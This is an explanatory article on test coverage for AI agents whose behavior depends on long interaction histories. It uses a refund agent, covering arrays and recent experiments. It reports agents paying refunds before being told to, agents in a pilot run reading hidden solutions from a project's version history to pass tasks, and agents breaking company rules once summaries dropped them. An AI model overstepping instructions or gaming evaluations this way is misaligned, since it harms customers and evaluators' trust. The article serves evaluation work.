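# Testing coverage for AI agents whose behavior depends on long interaction histories

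## What are histories, states and test coverage?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step. The model picks an action, such as looking up an order or sending a payment. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next action. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Some agents already handle money. *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025), an announcement from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes agents that look up orders, process refunds and update customer records without a human stepping in. *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, reports three further additions to AWS's customer service agents.

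What an agent does at step forty can depend on something that happened at step three, on a combination of earlier events, or on their order. Developers can't test every sequence of events that could lead to step forty before they release the agent. Software testers face a similar problem with network protocols and other programs whose responses depend on what they have already received. They have methods for choosing a small set of tests that includes a great many combinations of events, and a measure, called test coverage, of how many of those combinations a set of tests includes.

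### Agents, histories and states

A history is the ordered record of everything the agent has observed and done before its next action. If o is an observation (such as a customer's message or the result of a database lookup) and a is an action, the history at step t is h = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ). *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) uses this notation for agents that work in a computer terminal. The agent is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given a history. The rule is usually written π(a | h), which reads "the probability of action a after history h". Researchers call it a policy, but this section uses "rule" to avoid confusion with policies the agent may have to apply, such as a refund policy.

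As an example, a customer tells a shop's refund agent that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. In one history, this is the opening message, and the agent has just found the order, which is well within the return period. In another, the agent has already refused this customer once because the photograph showed a different kettle, and the customer has since said that a manager approved the refund. Although the final request is identical, the agent might approve it with probability 0.95 after the first history and 0.10 after the second (the figures are invented). This difference is reasonable, and a good clerk would also treat the two cases differently. The agent's behavior would be wrong if the customer's unchecked claim about the manager raised the second probability to 0.60. Dependence on history makes an agent useful, so the tester looks for the particular histories after which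 the agent takes the wrong action.

The rule uses probabilities because the same history can lead to different actions on different runs. Some of this variation comes from deliberate random sampling, but *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that commercial models can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove that randomness. The variation can be large. When Dang and colleagues gave small trained models eight independent attempts at each of a set of terminal tasks, one of the better models solved about 29 tasks at least once but only about 6 of them on all eight attempts.

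A state is everything about the agent and its surroundings at one moment that, together with the next input, determines the probabilities of what happens next. A history is the sequence of events that led to that state. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, in *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems*, give the example of a communication protocol, which may respond to the same packet differently depending on whether it is listening for a connection or already has one open. An engineer can list the states of a protocol, but nobody has such a list for a language model agent working in a company's systems. The agent can't observe the full state either, which is the reason *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) gives for defining the agent's rule for choosing actions in terms of histories.

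### Where the past survives

The most obvious place where an agent's history is stored is the context window, the text that the model reads each time it chooses an action. It contains the model's instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of earlier tool calls. The window is limited in size, and long tasks overflow it.

When that happens, the software around the model often replaces the older text with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance only becomes clear later. A summary can also change the details it keeps. "The customer says a manager approved this" may become "a manager approved this", and the model then has no record that the approval was only the customer's claim. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) writes ψ(h) for whatever remains of the history h after truncation or summarizing, and the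 model's choice depends on ψ(h) rather than on h itself. Two different histories that end in the same text are therefore the same case for the model, while two runs through identical events can lead to different behavior if their summaries differ.

Saved memory and files persist after a conversation ends. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a directory that the model can read and write across sessions. The example directory contains customer service guidelines and refund policies, and the model automatically receives an instruction to check the directory before doing anything else. A stale or misleading note there can change the model's answer even when nothing in the current conversation explains the change. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of risk, includes a case where an agent has memories of full refunds for lost packages and starts giving them to customers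 who signed for their deliveries.

An agent's past actions also leave lasting changes in the outside world, such as refunds paid, tickets opened and emails sent. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry state from one interaction to the next, lists task ledgers, permissions, credentials and outside commitments alongside memory. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested whether an agent could use a fact from an earlier conversation, such as an agreed refund amount. In the earlier conversation, the simulated user told the agent not to act on the fact yet. Some agents paid the refund anyway. The payment stayed in the database, so the later test recorded a success even though the agent had paid before the test began. Mishra and Mishra now count a success only if the database goes from wrong to right during the test itself.

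Hidden state is anything the agent or its environment carries forward that affects later behavior and that the tester does not see directly. Whether state is hidden depends on the tester as much as on the agent. For example, a memory directory is hidden state for a tester who does not know it exists, but not for one who reads it before every run.

### Tests, resets, oracles and coverage

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines testing as stimulating a system and observing its response. A stimulus can be database contents or configuration settings as well as typed input. A test of the refund agent therefore needs a known starting condition, a scripted series of events and a record of what the agent then did.

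A reset returns the agent and its surroundings to a known starting state, and a session is one continuous run from that clean start to its end. Everyday usage of "reset" is looser. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) uses the word for the hourly restarts of a coding assistant that ran for tens of hours and was warned five minutes before each restart to update its memory files. Because those files survived, the agent never returned to a clean start, so under the stricter definition all those hours make up a single session. For the refund agent, a full reset means emptying the context window, restoring the memory directory to a fixed copy, and putting the order and payment databases back as they were.

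A test then needs an oracle, which is whatever decides whether the behavior was correct. It may be a rule, a program, a person or another model. A program can check whether a payment exceeded the limit in the refund policy, but it is harder to check whether the agent misled the customer. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the company instructs its support agent never to tell customers that a refund was denied, and to say that the request is with the finance department, though nobody has sent it there. The benchmark marks a reply that follows the instruction as wrong, which seems right. An oracle that checked only whether the agent obeyed the company would have passed it.

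Coverage is the percentage of items on some list that a set of tests has exercised. This is close to the wording in the standard testing glossary reproduced by imbus, a software testing company. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, four on/off settings, taken two at a time, have 24 possible combinations of values. A set of tests in which 19 of them appear has coverage of 19/24, or 79%.

Coverage measures what the tests exercised, not how often the agent fails. An agent that passes every test has the same coverage as one that fails them all. Running each history fifty times also gives the same percentage as running it once, although if an agent fails one time in five after some history, a single run will miss the failure 80% of the time. A history that comes up every hour in real use counts the same as one that comes up once a decade. The percentage is also meaningless without the list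 of items it counts, as the refund agent shows.

### The refund agent and its histories

Let the tester of the refund agent keep track of ten types of event.

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| User correction | The customer tells the agent that it got something wrong |
| Tool error | A call to the order or payment system fails |
| Refund approved | The agent grants a refund |
| Refund refused | The agent turns a refund down |
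| Claim of authority | The customer says that someone in charge has already agreed |
| History summarized | Software replaces older text in the context window with a summary |
| New policy read | The agent opens a refund policy it has not seen before |
| Session resumed from memory | The agent restarts with an empty context window and its saved notes |
| Request for an exception | The customer asks for something outside the policy |
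| Supervisor message | A real supervisor writes to the agent |

The list is invented but plausible. In one task from the benchmark built on Era, a customer claims in a support ticket comment that a staff member already agreed to a full refund and a discount. In another, a large refund needs an approval that does not exist.

If the tester tracks only which of the ten events have occurred so far, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets, which is a manageable number. If each event occurs exactly once and the order matters, there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. *Testing Event Sequences*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, gives the same figure for an operator connecting ten devices to a control system. Running every order at one session per second would take exactly six weeks, and a session with a real agent takes much longer than a second. A well-funded laboratory with many machines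 could still run them all.

The third count is too large to test exhaustively on any budget. Real sessions are long and repeat events, and with ten possible events at each of fifty steps, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences. Running a billion sessions a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered a negligible fraction of them. Excluding implausible sequences, such as fifty supervisor messages in a row, still leaves too many to test. If only three of the ten events made sense at each step, there would be 3⁵⁰ sequences, about 7 × 10²³. Both counts would be higher if they included differences between tool errors and in customers' wording. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines an evaluation as observing only a finite subset of the possible histories.

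A single session in which all ten events occur once covers 100% of the events but only one of the 3,628,800 possible orders of all ten.

### Presence, order, adjacency and length

The trigger of a failure is the set of histories on which it occurs. Triggers can depend on the past in several ways, and tests that cover one of these thoroughly may be nearly useless for another.

In the simplest case, the agent's behavior depends on which events are present in its history. For example, the refund agent might start granting improper exceptions after both a tool error and a user correction, in either order. To find this failure, the tester varies which events occur and can ignore their order. A single session with all ten events includes every pair, but it could miss a failure that also requires some event to be absent. A supervisor message late in the session, for instance, could correct the agent's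 behavior. The tests therefore have to leave events out as well as include them. Testers can use covering arrays for this, which are compact sets of tests containing every combination of a few settings.

The order of events can also matter. Suppose the customer claims that a manager agreed, and a summary then records the claim as a fact. If the summary comes first, the claim stays in the context window in the customer's own words and does no harm. Both histories contain the same events, so they look identical in a test plan that tracks only which events occur. In reports of conventional software failures that involved sequences of events, NIST found that the failures generally depended on whether one event had happened at some point before another, even if other events came between them.

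Some failures depend on one event coming immediately after another. Suppose an agent approves a refund and the payment system immediately returns an error, although the money has gone out. The agent tries again and pays twice. If a customer message had arrived between the approval and the error, the agent might have looked at the order again and seen the payment. Covering every pair of events side by side takes more test sessions than covering every pair in order. Ten events form 90 ordered pairs, and a session in which each event occurs once covers 45 of those pairs in order but only 9 side by side. Covering all 90 side by side therefore takes at least ten such sessions. Kuhn and colleagues note that sequence tests in practice have mostly allowed other events in between, and that finding errors caused by adjacent events needs better methods.

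Behavior can also depend on how many times an event occurs or how long the history is. The agent may refuse two requests for an exception and grant the third, and no ordering of ten events that each occur once will reveal this. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a file system, where a second command to create the same file may trigger something other than the expected error message. Length can matter even when no particular event repeats. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the context window fills, and the coding assistant in *Is this machine playing?* grew less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so its operators restarted it.

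A longer history usually contains more kinds of event, so it is easy to confuse the effect of length with the effect of which events are present. To separate them, the tester can take a short history that the agent handles well, insert two hundred uneventful steps, such as routine order lookups, without changing the events that matter or their order, and run both versions many times. If the agent fails clearly more often on the padded version, length alone is enough to cause failures.

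## How do earlier events change what AI agents do?

To measure the effect of history, an experimenter has to keep the task the same and change only what comes before it. Otherwise, a mistake at step forty might be due to the difficulty of that step. Several experiments since 2025 have done this, first with chat models and more recently with agents that use tools.

### The same task, whole or in pieces

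In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split tasks with known answers into pieces. In one school math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know how long it will take to have 60 (five hours). In the full version, the model gets the whole problem in one message. In the sharded version, a second model plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn. It first asks how long Jay needs, and only later mentions his hourly rate, the target and the melting. A third version puts all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list, to check whether splitting the task lost any information.

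Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower in the sharded version than in the full one. Scores with the bulleted list were 95.1% as high as with the full version, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Scores fell even though models could try several times in the sharded version, where the conversation continued until the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. Two pieces were enough to lower scores in the two models that Laban and Hayashi tested for this.

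A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence about the effect of history. At the end of the sharded conversation, the simulated user repeated every piece in a single message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the bulleted list with nothing before it. The last message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the earlier conversation, which included the model's own wrong guesses, lowered the score by about 14 points.

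The sharded version mainly made the models less reliable. Laban and Hayashi ran each task ten times and compared the good runs (the 90th percentile) with the bad ones (the 10th). The good runs were only 16% worse in the sharded version, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Setting the temperature to zero for both the model and the simulated user still left a gap of about 30 points. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date.

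The effect persists in newer models. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 627 tasks of the same six kinds. When the tasks came in pieces, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by .137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, .164 for Grok 4.5, .193 for GPT-4o, .211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and .224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok had the highest score on whole tasks but not the smallest loss, so a high score on single messages doesn't guarantee a small loss over several turns.

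### Editing the model's earlier replies

A conversation spread over several messages differs from a single message in several ways, including that it contains the model's own replies. To find out how much those replies matter, Li and colleagues took finished conversations and kept the user's messages exactly as recorded, but replaced every model reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged". They then had the model write its final answer again.

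Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only .027, because large effects in opposite directions nearly canceled out. Scores rose by .223 on tasks where the model had to call functions, but fell by .133 on programming tasks, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful code. On the tasks with a pass/fail score, 303 of 595 failures turned into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes turned into failures. Shortening the history doesn't explain the gains, because in a set of 264 conversations, filler as long as the original replies raised scores by .068, about as much as the single word did (.069).

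Li and colleagues then selected 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse when given the task in pieces than when given it all at once. In each conversation, they replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's remaining messages, and let the model write new replies to them. They did this separately for every earlier reply, about six per conversation.

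At least one such edit improved the result in 151 of the 237 conversations (64%). Of the 157 conversations with a pass/fail score, 76 went from fail to pass. The effect of editing a reply had almost no correlation with the reply's distance from the final message (ρ = −.005). A tester therefore can't look only at the last few events before a failure.

The counts of 151 and 76 probably overstate what the edits did. The conversations were chosen because they had gone badly, so some would have gone better on a second try without an edit. Each also had about six chances to improve. Li and colleagues tested this by replaying 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, both with and without the edits. The edited replays scored .0847 higher on average. Of 219 edits, 57 gave a better result than the unedited replay, 127 gave the same result and 35 gave a worse one. The edits help on average, but chance may account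 for many of the individual rescues. Li and colleagues did not run this control on the other four models.

The results were also only partly repeatable. For each of 60 conversations, Li and colleagues ran the edit with the largest effect twice more at temperature zero. All three runs had the same outcome (the edit helped, hurt or did nothing) in 43 conversations (71.7%).

### Necessary but not sufficient

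These rescues are just as compatible with failures that depend on many events as with failures that depend on one, so they don't show which kind is more common.

Suppose the refund agent pays out wrongly only if three things have happened: the customer claimed that a manager had agreed, a summary recorded the claim as fact, and a tool error kept the agent from checking the order. If the tester removes any one of these events, the agent correctly refuses, so three different edits would each prevent the failure. If the failure needed ten events, ten different edits would each prevent it.

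If editing one turn prevents the failure, the original turn was necessary given the rest of that history. This doesn't show that the turn would be sufficient to cause the failure in an otherwise harmless history. The experiment therefore doesn't establish a maximum number of events that a failure can depend on.

The 86 conversations that no single edit improved don't set a lower limit either. If the customer claims a manager's approval twice and either claim alone would mislead the agent, the agent still fails when one is removed.

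When Li and colleagues replaced the second reply, the model also rewrote the replies after it, so one edit could change most of the later history. The user's messages stayed fixed, whereas a real customer who got "Acknowledged" in answer to a question would have responded to that. To find out whether a few events are sufficient to cause a failure, a tester would instead have to start with a history that the agent handles well, add only the suspected events, and see whether the failure appears.

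### Agents that carry on from task to task

The conversations above were short and mostly involved no tools. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work through many tasks in a row. They ran the same tasks once with a fresh session for each task and once in a persistent session, where the conversation and the agent's files carried over.

The experiments used two existing benchmarks. GAIA2 simulates a smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. Its tasks involve either finding information (Search) or carrying out actions (Execution), and a persistent session contained 4 to 20 of them. SWE-Bench Pro consists of real problems from software projects, and a session contained up to 40 of them. The project's code was reset to the correct starting version before each problem, but the conversation and the agent's own files were kept.

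The table gives the average success rate and the percentage of tasks that the agent solved on every run (five runs for GAIA2, three for SWE-Bench Pro). The first figure in each pair is for fresh sessions and the second for persistent ones.

| Tasks | Model | Average success (%) | Solved on every run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 Search | Opus 4.6 | 87.6 → 86.2 | 70.0 → 68.8 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 90.2 → 92.1 | 76.2 → 81.2 |
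| | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3 → 76.0 | 58.8 → 42.5 |
| GAIA2 Execution | Opus 4.6 | 83.2 → 80.2 | 67.4 → 61.1 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 70.9 → 68.2 | 47.4 → 33.7 |
| | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 70.1 → 63.8 | 38.9 → 30.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | 51.0 → 50.2 | 44.0 → 40.0 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 53.8 → 53.6 | 44.5 → 36.9 |
| | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4 → 44.3 | 41.2 → 30.5 |

DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points on average, while the other two models stayed close to their scores in fresh sessions. But the percentage of tasks solved on every run (last column) fell in eight of the nine rows, including some where the average barely moved. GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro lost 0.2 points on average but 7.6 points in the last column. A likely reason is that each run of a persistent session builds up a different history before the agent reaches a given task. Froger and colleagues give no margins of error for the last column, though, and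 single rows could be off by several points.

All three models worked differently in persistent sessions, whether or not their scores changed. They wrote 20 to 60% less text per task, and on GAIA2 this began with the second task, long before the context window was full. They also reused earlier work. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, so it would miss anyone past that point in a longer list, and the agent used the same script in later tasks. Among GAIA2 runs that used scripts to page through records, 77.2% succeeded when the script had a fixed stopping point and 86.7% when it checked that it had every record. This doesn't prove that the fixed stopping points caused the difference, since those scripts may have come up in harder tasks.

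Scores fell further when the agent kept more of its history. Froger and colleagues enlarged the context window fivefold on SWE-Bench Pro, so that hardly anything needed summarizing. GPT-5.4 then scored 4.3 points below its fresh-session average, Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 below and DeepSeek v4 Pro 15.1 below. Details lost in summaries therefore can't be the main cause of the decline on these tasks. The experiment doesn't separate the other possible causes, such as outdated beliefs and reduced effort, and it didn't vary the order of the tasks.

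Froger and colleagues excluded one pilot run because they had set up the software wrongly. In that run, agents in persistent sessions discovered that they could look up the correct solutions in the project's hidden version history, and by the third task they were solving everything. No agent did this in fresh sessions, where each reset erased what the agent had learned. An evaluator who tested only with resets would have missed this behavior.

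### Inherited habits and lost rules

The content of an agent's history can matter more than its length. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximize profit, while messages urged them to favor companies with low emissions. Every model except GPT-4o-mini kept pursuing profit for all 30 steps. The other models were then given the record of a session in which GPT-4o-mini had given in to the pressure, and took over partway through. Their instructions were unchanged, but several continued GPT-4o-mini's shift toward low-emission companies. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the stock-trading experiment. All of the newer models would have passed tests that started without a history. However, the takeover runs all continued a single recorded session, and the results were quite different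 in a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room.

An agent's earlier decision may also affect its next one. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a manager ordered a DeepSeek model to break a rule. The model followed the rule 25% of the time if its first turn had involved no pressure, and 95% of the time if it had already resisted pressure from a manager. Selection could explain part of this difference, because the second group includes only cases in which the model had already resisted once. If the effect is real, a test that applies pressure twice can make an agent look more robust than it is.

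Rules can also disappear from the history altogether. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and later asked them to do what the rule forbade. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was in the context window. After the software summarized the history, they broke it 30% of the time. They never broke it when the summary kept the rule, but did so 38% of the time when the summary dropped it. To confirm the cause, Chen gave one model, GLM-5.1, the same summary with and without the rule. Removing the rule raised the violation rate from 0% to 60%.

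Chen deliberately used very short summaries, and longer ones preserved the rules more often. How often agents broke the rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model read it. On a subset of the tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. An agent's test results may therefore no longer apply once its developer switches to a different summarizer.

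### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened.

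A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), describes a different problem, in which the model gives its history too little weight. A request that looks harmless by itself can be dangerous in light of what the user said earlier, sometimes in a separate conversation. In its internal tests of long conversations, OpenAI reported a 50% improvement in safe responses when the user was at risk of suicide or self-harm, and a 16% improvement when the danger was to other people. Without the starting rates, we can't tell how many unsafe responses remain.

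Independent measurements from 2026 don't support a general rule that models get steadily worse as a conversation goes on. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models a standing instruction, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and checked whether they still followed it later. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than the others, succeeding 62.4% of the time overall and dropping ten points between those turns. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still state the rule correctly when asked in a separate copy of the conversation, so asking an agent whether it remembers a rule is a poor way to test whether it follows it.

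Whether an agent keeps obeying a rule can also depend on whether the rule forbids something or requires it. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16. It always obeyed an instruction to include an incident number. Gemma 4 31B showed almost no decline. Across the whole experiment, failures rose with the amount of text in the context window, and the number of turns made no clear difference once Gamage accounted for the amount of text. Testers should therefore measure the length of a history in text as well as in turns.

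The subject of the conversation may also matter. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured changes inside models during conversations of up to 15 turns. The models moved furthest from their usual assistant persona in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and only slightly in those about coding and writing.

The longest sessions are in *ContextEcho*, by Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), who collected 57 real work sessions with coding agents, one of which ran to 9,643 steps. At various points they copied the session, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favorite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the original session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual manner of an AI assistant,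 which would typically say that it has no favorites.

In the session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than they did after equally long filler, so length alone can't explain the shift. It usually appeared early and didn't keep growing, and summarizing the history didn't reliably remove it. Prefixes from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, which suggests that coding work in general causes the shift, rather than particular events in one session.

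These results measure a change in manner, and an agent that names a favorite language hasn't necessarily become less safe. The size of the shift also depends on which model judges it. Over the full set of sessions, judge models from five families disagreed even on its direction. The models were also reading transcripts that other agents had produced, so their own long sessions might affect them differently. When Ding and colleagues added newer models in September 2026, Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing, with Fable 5.1 in between. Testers will have to repeat such measurements for each new model.

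## How does a covering array test combinations?

Testing every possible set of the refund agent's ten events would take 1,024 sessions. A covering array needs far fewer because it only has to cover every combination of a few events at a time, and each session covers many of these combinations.

### Factors, values and strength

A factor is a feature of a test that the tester varies among a small set of values. For the refund agent, "tool error" can be a factor with the values yes and no, or with values such as none, timeout and access denied. A t-way combination assigns a value to each of t factors, and t is called the strength. For example, "tool error = yes, user correction = no" is a two-way combination, or pair.

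The notation CA(N; t, k, v) stands for a covering array with N rows and k columns. Each row is a test, each column is a factor with v possible values, and every t-way combination appears in at least one row. Lei, Kacker and colleagues, in *IPOG*, give a small example that covers all pairs of three yes/no factors in four tests instead of eight. Here it is with three of the refund agent's events as the factors:

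| Test | Tool error | User correction | Claim of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Reading two columns downward together shows which combinations the tests cover. Tool error and claim of authority give no/no, no/yes, yes/yes and yes/no, which are all four possibilities. The other two pairs of columns also give all four. But no test contains all three events, so a failure that needs all three would go unnoticed.

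There are C(k, t) ways to choose t factors out of k, and each choice has vᵗ settings, so the tests have to cover C(k, t)·vᵗ combinations. For ten yes/no factors, that is 45 × 4 = 180 pairs and 120 × 8 = 960 three-way combinations. Each test gives every factor a value, so it covers one setting of every choice of t factors, or C(k, t) combinations. A single session with the refund agent therefore covers 45 pairs and 120 three-way combinations.

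Dividing the total by the number that each test covers shows that N must be at least vᵗ for any number of factors. The real number is higher because tests inevitably repeat some combinations. According to *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST tutorial (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), it is proportional to vᵗ log k. It therefore grows slowly as factors are added, but raising the strength by one multiplies it by roughly v. Adding values to each factor also increases it quickly. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) describes a system of 20 controls with 10 settings each. The system has 10²⁰ full combinations, but 180 tests cover all the pairs, and at least 100 are needed to do so.

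### The refund agent's ten events

Six tests are enough to cover all 180 pairs of the refund agent's events. In this table the events are the rows, the tests are the columns, and 1 means that the event occurs:

| Event | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool error | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refund approved | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
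| Refund refused | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claim of authority | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| History summarized | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New policy read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Session resumed from memory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Request for an exception | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Supervisor message | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The table follows a construction that *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) credits to Kleitman and Spencer. Every event occurs in Test 1, so any two events occur together there. Each event also occurs in two of the other five tests, and no two events have the same pair of tests. Because their pairs differ, each of the two events occurs at least once without the other. The two pairs include at most four of the five tests, so in at least one test neither event occurs.

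Five tests form exactly ten different pairs, so an eleventh event would require a seventh test. In general, N tests can cover all pairs of up to C(N−1, ⌈N/2⌉) yes/no factors, where ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. Seven tests are enough for 15 factors, eight for 35 and ten for 126.

These six tests can still miss a failure that depends on only three conditions. Suppose the agent pays a refund it should have refused when a summary has dropped the order's details, a tool error stops the agent from looking them up again, and the supervisor doesn't write to it. A summary and a tool error occur together only in Test 1, where the supervisor also writes, so all six tests pass.

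A strength of 3 would catch this failure. The tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues includes an array that covers all 960 three-way combinations of ten yes/no factors in 13 tests, but 12 are enough. The first row of a 12-test array is 11011100010. Each of the next ten rows is the previous row with its last digit moved to the front, and the twelfth row is all zeros. After any one column is deleted, any three of the remaining ten contain all eight combinations of 0 and 1.

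No set of 11 tests could do this. The tests with a tool error and the tests without one must each cover all pairs of the other nine factors, which takes at least six tests per group, or 12 in total.

### How many random tests would it take?

A simpler method is to flip a coin for each event in each test. A random test contains any given three-way combination with probability 1/8, so N random tests all miss it with probability (7/8)ᴺ. Adding up this probability for all 960 combinations gives an upper limit, called a union bound, on the chance that the tests miss at least one of them:

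P(at least one missing) ≤ 960 × (7/8)ᴺ

For 74 tests the bound is 0.049, so 74 random tests cover every three-way combination with a probability of just over 95%. The bound is slightly pessimistic, but the number of tests needed to reach 95% is at most one lower. When Kuhn and colleagues generated random tests until they had covered every combination, they needed 61.

Most of these tests are needed only to cover the last few combinations. Thirteen random tests cover 82% of the 960 on average, and twenty cover 93%. A tester who doesn't need every combination therefore gains much less from a covering array.

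The larger random set also covers more combinations of higher strength. There are 3,360 four-way combinations of the ten events. The 13 tests can contain at most 2,730 of them (81%), while 74 random tests contain about 99% on average. Kuhn and colleagues point out that a larger array may find more failures than a compact one for this reason. Comparing 13 tests with 74 is fair only if the goal is three-way coverage and each session takes a lot of time or effort. Agent sessions often do, since one may take many minutes and the tester may want to repeat it.

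The same calculation shows why the number of tests grows so slowly with the number of factors, k. If sets of N tests miss fewer than one combination on average, at least one set must miss none. In general, t·vᵗ·ln(kv) tests, rounded up, are always enough, and k appears only inside the logarithm.

### Building an array one factor at a time

The construction with six tests works only for pairs of yes/no factors. For other cases, testers usually use software such as ACTS, a free tool from NIST and the University of Texas at Arlington. ACTS uses the IPOG algorithm, which starts with a few factors and adds the others one at a time.

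*In-Parameter-Order* (Lei, 2005) works through an example with three factors, two with two values each and a third with three. For the refund agent, the first two could be tool error and claim of authority, and the third could be the kind of summary (none, detailed or brief). IPOG begins with the four combinations of the first two factors, then adds the third in two steps.

The first step, horizontal growth, gives each existing test a value for the new factor. The algorithm picks whichever value covers the most new pairs. The second step, vertical growth, adds tests for the pairs that are still missing.

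| Test | Tool error | Claim of authority | Summary | Source of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | none | Horizontal growth |
| 2 | no | yes | detailed | Horizontal growth |
| 3 | yes | no | brief | Horizontal growth |
| 4 | yes | yes | none | Horizontal growth |
| 5 | yes | no | detailed | Vertical growth |
| 6 | no | yes | brief | Vertical growth |

The summary factor adds 12 pairs, six with tool error and six with claim of authority. In Test 4, the value "none" covers two new pairs, while "detailed" or "brief" would cover only one, because Test 2 or Test 3 already covers the other pair. Horizontal growth leaves four pairs uncovered. Test 5 covers two of them with a detailed summary, a tool error and no claim, and Test 6 covers the other two with a brief summary, a claim and no tool error. Six tests is the minimum because each of the three summary values has to appear both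 with and without a tool error.

IPOG doesn't always find the minimum, because it makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revises it. Lei and colleagues apply it to three yes/no factors and one factor with three values, at strength 3. The algorithm starts with eight tests and ends with 14, although 12 would be enough. Those 12 tests combine the first value of the fourth factor with the four tests in the small table above, the second value with the same four tests after swapping every yes and no, and the third value with either group. For ten yes/no factors, the 2010 tutorial lists 10 tests from ACTS for all pairs and 20 for all three-way combinations, while the minimums are 6 and 12.

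For most values of t, k and v, nobody knows the minimum number of tests. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, settled five cases. They proved that covering all three-way combinations of 17, 18, 19 or 20 yes/no factors takes at least 18 tests, and that covering all four-way combinations of 18 such factors takes at least 36. Arrays of these sizes were already known, so they had to rule out smaller ones. The computer search took almost 512 days and, for three-way combinations, excluded only one possible size, 17 tests. A tester loses little by using an array with a few more tests than the minimum.

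### Impossible combinations

Some combinations can't occur. Suppose the supervisor writes to the refund agent only when a customer has asked for an exception. Test 5 in the table of ten events has a supervisor message without such a request, so nobody can run it. Deleting it would leave 14 pairs that can occur untested, such as a summarized history without a user correction.

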